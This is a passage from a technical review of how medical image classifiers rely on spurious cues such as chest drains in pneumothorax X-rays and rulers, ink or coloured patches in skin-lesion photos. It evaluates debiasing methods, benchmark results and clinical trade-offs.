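The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A hospital may be able to take this from its records, but an automatic detector will make mistakes, and each mistake moves the score in the wrong direction. If a detector wrongly reports a drain in the patient without one, the score of 0.40 falls to 0.18 instead of rising to 0.67, and that patient may have an untreated pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen could keep only their drain detector's most confident outputs, but a hospital could not discard patients whose detector outputs were uncertain.

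The DenseNet's gain on misaligned images is too large to be chance, but with 100 test images, smaller differences between methods are not reliable. After recalibration, both foundation models scored higher on misaligned images than on aligned ones, as would happen if a drain now counted as evidence against pneumothorax. For MedImageInsight the difference was 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.09, so recalibration may have overcorrected, or the test may have included unusually easy misaligned cases.

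Like the output of a network trained on balanced groups, a recalibrated score is not the patient's probability of having a pneumothorax. To get that probability, a hospital has to apply the formula in reverse with its own prevalence for each group. The drain then affects the result again, but the size of its effect depends on the prevalences at that hospital instead of those in the training set.

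## Debiasing methods on skin images

Skin photographs often contain several possible cues at once, such as a ruler, ink and dark corners. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, gave networks extra clinical information about each lesion, but the scores did not improve. If the networks were relying on cues outside the lesion, removing those cues might force them to use the lesion itself. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove seven kinds of mark together.

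### Unlearning seven marks at once

They used a method called Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), which adds small extra classifiers, or heads, to the network. Each head reads the network's internal features and predicts whether the image contains one of the seven marks. Training has two stages:

1. The network learns the diagnosis alone, over 100 passes through the data.
2. Over another 100 passes, each head learns to detect its mark, while the layers that compute the features receive the opposite correction, multiplied by 0.3.

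In the second stage, training makes the heads better at finding marks while reducing the information about marks that the feature layers pass to them. Ideally, the features then describe the lesion but not the ruler.

Using the marks would raise a network's score on an ordinary test set, so the team built "trap sets", in which the links between marks and malignancy were stronger than usual in training and reversed in testing. They also tested on the Interactive Atlas, which has dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs of the same cases. The table gives mean AUROCs over five splits.

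| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Averaged surroundings | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| ResNet-18 | Seven heads | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Averaged surroundings | 0.558 | 0.724 | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | Seven heads | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

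Only ResNet-18 can be compared with and without correction. Adding the seven heads raised its score on the trap test from slightly below chance to chance, but replacing the surroundings of every lesion with an average image worked better. The corrected ResNet-152 beat Inception-v4 by 0.067 on ordinary photographs, but with no uncorrected ResNet-152 for comparison, that lead may come from the larger network rather than the correction.

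Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for skin images. They also tried adding training data with marks labeled by software, attaching the heads to later layers, and making them deeper, but none of these changes helped.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the heads one at a time, so one harmful head could have spoiled the result. A deeper problem may be that when rulers and melanoma appear together in training, a head can predict the ruler partly from signs of melanoma, so the reversed correction removes those signs too.

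### Using the marks to define groups

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, switched to Group DRO. They grouped images by diagnosis and by which of the seven marks were present, which gives 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups. More than 90 of these occurred among the 12,360 training images, so those groups averaged fewer than 140 images each. Software labeled the marks in most of the images.

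They also made the trap sets adjustable, from a random split to the strongest distortion. At the strongest setting, the correlations between each mark and melanoma were:

| Mark | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Gel border | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Coloured patch | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Hair | −0.28 | 0.30 |

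The trap works for dark corners, rulers, gel borders and hair, but it is weak for ink and does not work for patches. No melanoma image in the archive contains a patch, so no split can associate patches with melanoma. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion scores higher on this test by doing so.

On the strongest trap test, the AUROC was 0.58 for standard training and 0.68 for Group DRO. The team then added NoiseCrop, which changes only the test images. It replaces everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture, which also hides the lesion's size. With NoiseCrop, Group DRO reached 0.74 and standard training rose above 0.72, so the advantage of Group DRO shrank from 0.10 to at most about 0.02. As with last-layer retraining and recalibration on chest X-rays, standard training had learned useful features that the cue was overriding.

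The paper compares its result of 0.74 with the 2020 study's 0.54, but the comparison is of little use because the earlier study used a different network and a much smaller dataset.

The gains carried over only partly to four outside test sets. Group DRO without NoiseCrop helped on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images, and on the Atlas's ordinary photographs when the training bias was strong. It didn't help on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. PAD-UFES-20, a set of 531 smartphone images, was the only test set on which the full pipeline did consistently better than standard training.

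Bissoto and colleagues noticed that the test sets with the most reliable gains shared marks with the training data (dark corners in PH2 and ink in PAD-UFES-20). They concluded that the networks had learned to ignore the known marks but not to rely on clinical signs instead. Four test sets are too few to establish that pattern firmly. Bissoto and colleagues also suspect that NoiseCrop hurt elsewhere because it removed weak cues that nobody had labelled, in which case the scores without it are too optimistic. But NoiseCrop also removes lesion size and the surrounding skin, which can be legitimate evidence.

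### Choosing features with a few clicks

NoiseCrop needs an outline of every lesion. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, replaced the outline with a few points. A person clicks on the lesion and on the background or a mark, and the method works out which of the network's features respond more to the lesion. For each feature *c*, it computes

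$$S_c=\alpha\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{lesion}}f_c(k)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{mark}}f_c(k),$$

where *f<sub>c</sub>*(*k*) is the strength of the feature at point *k*. It then sets the 90% of features with the lowest scores to zero for that image and leaves the network's weights alone.

If α is 0.4 and there is one point of each kind, a feature with strength 3 on the lesion and 1 on the ruler scores 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A feature with strengths 4 and 3 scores −0.2, so it ranks lower although it responds more strongly to the lesion. Lowering α to 0.2 increases the penalty for responding to the ruler.

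The table gives AUROCs on the strongest trap test, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Human input for each image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 0.584 |
| NoiseCrop | Outline of the lesion | 0.727 |
| Feature selection | One point on the lesion, one on the background | 0.682 |
| Feature selection | 20 points on each | 0.733 |
| Feature selection, α = 0.2 | One point on the lesion, one on a mark | 0.722 |
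| Feature selection, α = 0.2 | 20 points on each | 0.750 |

Most of the gain comes from the first pair of points. The method's result of 0.750 beats NoiseCrop's by less than NoiseCrop's spread between runs (0.031), so the better reason to prefer the method is that it needs less work.

Two clicks take little effort, but a clinic would need them for every new patient, just as recalibration needs every patient's drain status. The experiment took its lesion and background points at random from existing outlines, so it doesn't show how well hurried clinicians would choose them. The trap test has the same gap for patches as before.

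### Unlearning ink and rulers separately

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei returned to unlearning, with one head for one mark, and tested three versions. The first was LNTL. The second, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), alternates between two steps. The head first learns to detect the mark, and then the feature layers change so that the head can only guess. The second step lowers a "confusion loss", which for a head with two answers is

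$$-\tfrac12\left(\log p_{\text{ink}}+\log p_{\text{no ink}}\right).$$

If the head gives ink a 95% probability, the loss is 1.52. Its minimum is 0.69, when the head gives both answers 50%. The third version, CLGR, combines the confusion loss with LNTL's reversed correction.

They skewed the ISIC images to reproduce the false alarms in Winkler's studies, then trained on them. They tested on Winkler's 130 lesions from Heidelberg, photographed with and without ink. Winkler's ruler images were not available, so they pasted rulers onto the images without ink. The AUROCs are means over six runs.

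| Method | Ink experiment, plain | Ink experiment, inked | Ruler experiment, plain | Ruler experiment, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best head recovered 63% of the AUROC lost to ink and 76% of that lost to rulers. The order of the methods is less certain, because LNTL and CLGR differed by 0.008 on inked images and each varied by about 0.02 between runs.

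Comparing the same lesions with and without a mark gives the clearest evidence that a correction can reduce the mark's effect in skin images. Unlearning also worked with no benign inked lesions in the training set, whereas Group DRO would have needed some.

However, the test does not measure false alarms on harmless moles, the most important harm in Winkler's ink study. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report only AUROCs, so a corrected network could still raise false alarms on most inked moles. The lesions are also easy to classify, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 on plain images, so the test could easily miss damage to the network's ability to classify harder ones.

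These results are compatible with the 2020 failure because Winkler's pairs change one mark on an easy lesion, while the trap test reverses several correlations at once on ISIC's harder images.

The same paper used a head to remove traces of the camera, with the image's dimensions as a proxy for the camera model. On 852 ordinary photographs from the Asan collection, TABE raised the AUROC of a ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of a ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. The ResNet-101 did worse with TABE on all five outside test sets. A further comparison, of networks with two heads, overstates the gains because its baseline is labeled ResNeXt-101 but all five of its scores are those of EfficientNet-B3.

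### Penalising the patch

Nearly half of ISIC's benign images have a coloured patch. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a network to give the patch no importance. Their method follows the patch's pixels through the network and splits the output into two parts, β from the patch and γ from everything else. Training then minimises

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,|\beta|,$$

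so the network pays for any contribution from the patch. Software found the patches by looking for regions whose colour was far from that of light skin, a rule that would presumably work less well on darker skin.

| Training | AUROC, test images without patches | AUROC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, without the patched training images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty (an older method) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
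| Patch penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The penalty gained 0.02 over standard training, but deleting every patched image from the training set gained half that. The older method used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues could run it only with very small batches, so its poor result is not a fair test.

### Finding the hidden groups

The other two patch methods do not need patch labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, the clustering method that Saab and colleagues tried on pneumothorax. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE splits each class into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious clusters before running Group DRO. Benign images with and without patches separated clearly in the network's features, even without patch labels.

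In June 2026, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, used the network's mistakes in place of clusters. Their network is a tree:

1. A network with one output per class trains for a single pass through ISIC.
2. Images it gets right go to an "easy" branch for their class, and images it gets wrong go to a "hard" branch.
3. Each branch gets its own output, and the whole network trains again. The split can repeat once more.
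4. For a new image, the branch with the highest output gives the diagnosis.

Garg and colleagues follow GEORGE's test protocol, with 19,124 training, 2,390 validation and 2,392 test images and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs. The protocol uses AUROC on all images, on images without patches, and on lesions whose diagnosis was confirmed by histopathology (laboratory examination under a microscope). They copied the scores for standard training, Group DRO and GEORGE from earlier work and ran the other methods themselves. The last column is calculated, as explained below.

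| Method | All images | Without patches | Histopathology | Benign with patch against malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 | about 1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.95 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.93 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 | about 1 |
| Tree of Garg and colleagues | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 | about 1 |

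Garg and colleagues present their tree as the best method on ISIC. On images without patches, its AUROC is 0.002 higher than that of standard training. With about 230 malignant test images, the standard error of such an AUROC is about 0.012, so the table doesn't show that any method beats standard training.

### Why benign images without patches are the hard group

The training set has 7,420 benign images with a patch, 9,861 benign images without one and 1,843 malignant images. A network that detects patches can classify 43% of the benign images from the patch alone. It must use the lesion itself to distinguish the other 57% from the malignant images, which is difficult. Lesions with histopathology labels are even harder to classify, because doctors mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious.

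Unlike undrained pneumothorax, which is rare, benign lesions without a patch are the largest group in the training set, at 52%, so standard training already gives them most of the weight. Garg and colleagues list them among the minority groups that their tree isolates, but their difficulty sets them apart. The tree's easy benign branch received 99.7% of the patched images, and the hard one received 47% of the unpatched ones.

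The AUROC on all images is a weighted mean of two comparisons, benign images with a patch against malignant ones and benign images without a patch against malignant ones. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, standard training gives

$$0.957\approx 0.43\times A_{\text{patch}}+0.57\times 0.922,$$

so *A*<sub>patch</sub> is about 1. Group DRO and GEORGE come out at about 0.95. They may well have relied less on the patch, but that could only lower their scores here. The benefit of ignoring patches would appear on malignant lesions that have one, and ISIC has none. By contrast, the CheXpert test of SpurCon had hundreds of images in each misaligned group.

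Rieger and colleagues' score of 0.89 on images without patches cannot be compared with the scores in this table because they used a different split and trained only the last layers of a VGG16 network. Their baseline was 0.87, compared with 0.922 here.

### Last-layer retraining with pasted patches

No malignant images had patches, so in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) pasted patches onto some, 60 for validation and 479 for testing. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original data, in which only benign images had patches, and then retrained its last layer on the validation images.

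| Group | Test images | Standard training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 1,658 | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 1,658 | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 479 | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 479 | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues call malignant lesions without a patch the worst group because accuracy on them was lowest after standard training, and they report that accuracy on this group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. After retraining, however, accuracy was lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose to 77.7%.

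Much of that rise probably comes from a change in the cut-off for flagging a lesion. The retrained network catches more cancers, but it also flags 22% of benign lesions without a patch, up from 6%. If the scores for benign and malignant lesions are normally distributed with equal variance, the accuracies on images without patches correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92 before retraining and 0.90 after it. This agrees with the table from Garg and colleagues, in which last-layer retraining did not change the AUROC.

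Pasted patches gave odd results. A patch should have made the standard network more likely to call a melanoma benign, but the network was equally accurate on melanomas with and without one. After retraining, it was almost perfect on malignant lesions with a patch and much worse on those without. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since all the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would test this.

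Le and colleagues also examined what the network's features responded to. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which removed features that responded only to patches or to the edges of the image. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Refitting the last layer can only raise or lower the weight of such a feature as a whole, so it cannot separate the two responses. This evidence comes from heat maps of selected features in a single medical dataset, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

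## Judging whether a benchmark gain helps patients

The network that Le and colleagues retrained caught more skin cancers but raised more false alarms, and a clinic would have to decide whether that tradeoff was worthwhile. Worst-group accuracy can't settle this because it doesn't measure how many patients are affected. A higher score helps patients only if the worst group contains the patients at risk, the cue is unreliable where doctors use the model, and the gain doesn't bring too many false alarms.

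Pneumothorax without a drain mostly meets the condition about risk. Healthy patients with a drain are misaligned too, but better accuracy on them only prevents false alarms about people whom staff are already watching. Undrained cases also vary in how much they need treatment. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, cite a rule that doctors can safely observe a traumatic pneumothorax without draining it if the largest pocket of air on a CT scan measures 35 mm or less. A correction that found only more 10 mm pockets would raise the benchmark score but change the treatment of few patients. Patients on a ventilator are an exception because they can deteriorate if the diagnosis is late.

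A network that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax keeps its average accuracy as long as drains predict pneumothorax as well as they did in training. Under those conditions, correcting the network lowers its average accuracy, so the only reason to do it is to help patients in the worst group. If drains become less predictive, the uncorrected network gets worse on average too.

### 1,000 emergency X-rays

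Suppose an emergency department takes 1,000 chest X-rays, none showing a drain, and 20 of the patients have an untreated pneumothorax. The original model finds 60% of these cases and raises a false alarm for 3% of the other patients. A corrected model finds 85% and raises a false alarm for 10%. If undrained pneumothorax was the worst group for both models, the benchmark gain would be 25 percentage points.

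| | Original model | Corrected model | Original model, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cases found | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Untreated cases missed | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 29% | 15% | 14% |

The corrected model finds five more patients but raises 69 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra patient. The last column shows what the original model would do if the hospital lowered its cut-off until it also raised 98 false alarms. It would find 16 cases if the scores for patients with and without a pneumothorax follow bell curves of equal width. In this example, the correction therefore accounts for about one of the five extra patients, and the change in cut-off accounts for the other four. In a benchmark that compares models at different false-alarm rates, the whole gain appears to come from the correction.

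The harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on how the hospital uses the output. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports that X-rays at the Munich group's hospital waited about an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, although the group estimated that an experienced radiologist reads one in one to two minutes. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway and the model only changes the order, a missed patient waits as long as before, and each false alarm delays the others slightly. The 69 extra false alarms would put roughly 70 to 140 minutes of reading ahead of other patients, spread over 1,000 X-rays. But if doctors take a negative output as reassurance, the three or eight missed patients might go home.

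The trade-off gets worse when the disease is rarer. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of X-rays from an emergency department, reports that only 0.38% showed a pneumothorax. At that prevalence, 1,000 X-rays would include about four cases. The corrected model would find one more case than the original but would still raise about 70 more false alarms.

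The invented figures are close to those of a real product. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray on patients of whom 2.0% had a pneumothorax, the same share as in the example. At the lowest cut-off reported, the product had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and 23% of its alarms were correct. The radiologists' written reports also had a sensitivity of 70%, but 78% of their positive findings were correct. The product could therefore have helped those radiologists only by finding cases they missed, and the overall sensitivities don't show how many of those it found.

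### A commercial product on undrained cases

Seah and colleagues' test of Annalise CXR is still the most encouraging evidence on undrained patients. They had decided before the test that the smallest drop in AUROC that would matter clinically was 0.05, and the AUROC for simple pneumothorax was no lower on studies without a drain (0.986) than overall. The product also did well on tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side and can kill the patient within minutes if untreated. Its AUROC for tension pneumothorax was 0.998 on the studies without a drain, which included 39 of the 49 tension cases.

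If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 would mean that a hospital accepting false alarms in 5% of patients could find about 93% of simple pneumothoraces. In the emergency example, it would find 18 or 19 of the 20 cases, with 49 false alarms, which is far better than either invented model. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers chose test cases to cover a wide range of disease, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

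Annalise CXR's 124 training labels included drains, fractures and air under the skin, all of which often accompany a pneumothorax. Seah and colleagues credit these labels for the result, but they also suggest that the product may be less affected by such cues because it detects pneumothorax so well. They expect it might rely more on accompanying features for findings it detects poorly.

Their results apply better to an emergency department than to a mixed ward, because the AUROC without a drain compares undrained patients only with each other. In the published counts, 101 of the 166 simple pneumothoraces had a drain, as did 179 of the 2,391 other studies. Only 3% of all pairs match an undrained pneumothorax with a drained patient who has no pneumothorax, so the AUROC on those pairs could have been as low as about 0.5 without contradicting any published figure. That is the worst case, not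 an estimate, but a ward that ranks drained and undrained patients in one list would need the actual number.

### Reader studies since 2025

Nakamura and colleagues compared pneumothorax detection with and without a chest tube in patients diagnosed by CT. They ran Fujifilm's CXR-AID software on X-rays of emergency and intensive care patients lying on their backs, and counted each side of the chest separately. They report that the software found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). A detection counted only if the software's heat map highlighted a region where the CT showed a pneumothorax, so a response to the tube alone would not usually have counted.

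This result is reassuring, but a sample of 114 pneumothoraces is too small to rule out a sizeable gap between drained and undrained cases. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favour of undrained cases to 20 points in favour of drained ones, without accounting for patients who contributed several images. Size mattered much more, as the software's sensitivity was 97% for pneumothoraces above 35 mm and 45% for smaller ones, after adjustment for repeated images.

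Nakamura and colleagues also excluded 22 of 136 pneumothoraces because doctors had inserted a tube between the X-ray and the CT. When the X-ray came first, it showed an untreated pneumothorax that someone then decided to drain. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared software with an emergency physician, also excluded 32 of 1,075 patients because of intervening treatment. These exclusions make sense because treatment changes the amount of air, so the CT no longer matches the X-ray. But they probably remove urgent cases that the software should have flagged.

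Six intensive care doctors also read the Tokyo X-rays, first alone and then with the heat maps. The software raised the sensitivity of the three residents from 46.8% to 57.3%. It did not significantly change the sensitivity of the three specialists, but it raised their specificity from 90.9% to 95.6%. Nakamura and colleagues did not report these gains separately for patients with and without a tube.

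In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 readers read 125 X-rays with and without software from the company Lunit, a month apart. With the software, the AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.837 for junior radiographers and from 0.908 to 0.933 for board-certified radiologists. Ho and colleagues tested whether the readers' accuracy depended on the size of the pneumothorax, the type of X-ray view, or the presence of skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. They did not include drains in this analysis.

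Neither reader study shows whether software helps doctors find more undrained pneumothoraces, and both are retrospective. A prospective trial would need to follow undrained patients separately and record how soon doctors diagnosed and treated them.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a developer report, does give results for images without drains. It describes a pneumothorax model that AI coding agents built to a clinical specification. Sensitivity was about 60% and specificity 84% overall, and 68% and 85% on images without a drain. At the rates for images without a drain, the model would find about 14 of the 20 cases in the 1,000 emergency X-rays and raise about 147 false alarms, which is worse on both counts than the invented corrected model. The report explains that the default cut-off favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive,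 but that greater harm is a reason to favour sensitivity.

In the same report, the share of false positives that occur on images with drains fell from 40% to 19% after the correction. The report presents this as evidence that the correction worked, since the expected share would be 16% if drains played no role. But the share can also fall because the model produces more false positives on other images, so the number of false positives on images with and without drains would be more convincing.

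### Drains, cables and the gap between men and women

Reliance on a cue can also harm groups of patients defined by something else, such as sex. Earlier researchers had found that chest X-ray classifiers differ in accuracy between men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced much of this gap for pneumothorax to chest drains.

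They trained a ResNet-50 on ChestX-ray14 and another on CheXpert, then clustered the images by the network's internal features, separately for diseased and healthy patients. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, and found that the best and worst clusters had different shares of images with drains. The paper describes the worst pneumothorax clusters as having more drains than average and the worst healthy clusters as having fewer. A network that relied on drains would show the opposite pattern, so the paper may have swapped the two descriptions. Their direct check is clearer, because the network gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both collections, in both sexes, and in patients with and without the disease.

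In the CheXpert images with drain labels, drains were about equally common in men and women with a pneumothorax (50.5% and 50.2%). Among patients without one, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women. A program that only detected drains would therefore identify pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.64 in men and 0.68 in women, even without using the patient's sex. On CheXpert test images with the natural mix of drains, the network's AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

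A non-significant result does not prove that the gap disappeared, and other diseases differed between the best and worst clusters. Olesen and colleagues caution that the drain labels, which came partly from non-experts, may not represent the whole collection. Balancing the test images shows that drains contribute to the measured gap, but not that a network trained to ignore drains would perform equally well on men and women.

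The same method turned up heart monitor (ECG) cables as a cue that nobody had reported for atelectasis. The researchers noticed the cables while looking through the clusters and labelled 100 images from each of four clusters.

| Cluster | Images with ECG cables |
|---|---|
| Atelectasis, best predictions | 99% |
| Atelectasis, worst predictions | 50% |
| No atelectasis, best predictions | 10% |
| No atelectasis, worst predictions | 95% |

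The network evidently did well when cables and atelectasis went together and badly when they did not. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may also explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis, but they give no counts of cables by sex.

Olesen and colleagues warn that methods that force equal scores for men and women often worsen results for the better-served group. If drains cause the gap between men and women, a correction aimed at drains addresses the cause.

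### When removing the cue lowers accuracy

The main argument against correction is that drains may be linked to pneumothorax at every hospital. If so, a network that uses this link would be more accurate everywhere than one that ignores it.

We can roughly estimate the loss in pooled AUROC from Kina and Petersen's recalibration results. The table compares their DenseNet's pooled AUROC before and after recalibration, again assuming an AUROC of 0.73 for pairs of patients with the same drain status.

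| Aligned share in both classes | Original output | Recalibrated output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 58% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Recalibration improves the pooled score only if the aligned share falls below about 58%. At a hospital where the share stayed at 75%, as in the training data, the score would fall by 0.12. A correction can make predictions worse for every patient if it also damages the features that describe the lung. Kina and Petersen criticize methods that remove all information correlated with the drain for this reason, since some of that information may be evidence of disease.

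The usual reply is that the link between chest tubes and pneumothorax changes, and published counts do vary. Tubes were present in 75% of Munich patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 61% of simple pneumothoraces in Seah and colleagues' test set, and 44% of pneumothoraces in Tokyo. Among images without a pneumothorax, tubes appeared in 13% in Munich and 7% in Seah and colleagues' set. Some of this variation comes from how each team selected its images, so the counts don't measure how much practice differs between hospitals. They also don't show how the link changes at one hospital over time.

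There are reasons to expect the link between a cue and a disease to change, though. A hospital that adopts the 35 mm rule will drain fewer small pneumothoraces, and the median pneumothorax in Tokyo measured 24 mm. Moving the software from intensive care to the emergency department changes the link immediately, because almost no emergency patients have a drain. Equipment matters more for site cues. A hospital that replaces its scanners or metal tokens can remove the trace a network had learned, or make its images resemble those of a hospital with a different prevalence.

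The reply is strongest for site cues. For drains, whether the loss of 0.12 matters depends on the disputed question of what the software should detect. Most of the lost performance came from ranking patients with drained pneumothoraces above healthy patients without drains, which matters only if the software is meant to report treated pneumothoraces as well as new ones.

### Better labels, a drain output and subgroup reports

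Some of the most useful changes, such as better labels, need no new training method. But even experts miss findings on X-rays. The Tokyo specialists, reading without software, found only 65.6% of the pneumothoraces that CT confirmed. If their readings had been the reference labels, those labels would have marked about a third of the cases as healthy, and correct detections of these cases by software would have counted as false positives.

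Relabelling images from CT scans can correct the old labels but introduce a new cue, because only patients who had a CT can be included. In Tokyo, 71% of the patients without a pneumothorax had come in with trauma, compared with 26% of those with one, presumably because doctors routinely scan injured patients. A network trained on images chosen this way could learn that a neck collar or a spinal board means there is no pneumothorax.

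Adding a second output for drains takes less work, and Annalise CXR already has one because it reports a score for each of its 124 findings. A hospital could use it to put patients with a likely pneumothorax and no visible drain at the top of the list, which a single pneumothorax score doesn't allow. The drain output could also supply the drain status needed for recalibration. But if the detector wrongly reported a drain in 10% of undrained patients, two of the 20 untreated cases would lose their priority. Showing the drain output beside the pneumothorax score, so that a doctor can quickly check for a tube, is safer than letting it lower anyone's priority automatically.

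Subgroup results let a hospital see whether a product suits its patients, although reporting them doesn't improve the software. Market approval alone does not provide that information. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a comparison of nine products on the same 394 X-rays. All nine had the CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union, yet their sensitivities ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%. The preview gives no separate results for X-rays with and without a chest drain, or information on whether manufacturers had to supply them.

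Results can also change after approval. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) followed two products that look for blood clots in the lungs. Their performance in routine use differed considerably from the figures that supported their clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, and was lower for smaller clots. Performance was broadly consistent across age, sex and type of patient, although some groups were too small for firm conclusions.

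That study took its labels from reports by doctors who could already see the software's output. If a radiologist trusts a negative output and overlooks an undrained pneumothorax, the report is negative and the software's miss counts as a correct answer. Hospitals could find some of these misses by looking for patients who got a chest drain within a day of a negative X-ray. A radiologist would have to reread those X-rays, because a few of the patients will have developed the pneumothorax after the X-ray was taken.

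The main obstacle is the small number of cases. A standard error of 2.5 percentage points at 80% sensitivity requires 256 untreated pneumothoraces. Collecting that many would take 12,800 X-rays at the invented department's 2% prevalence and about 67,000 at 0.38%. Several hospitals would have to pool their counts, and they should also keep each hospital's results separate, since the link between drains and pneumothorax may differ between them.
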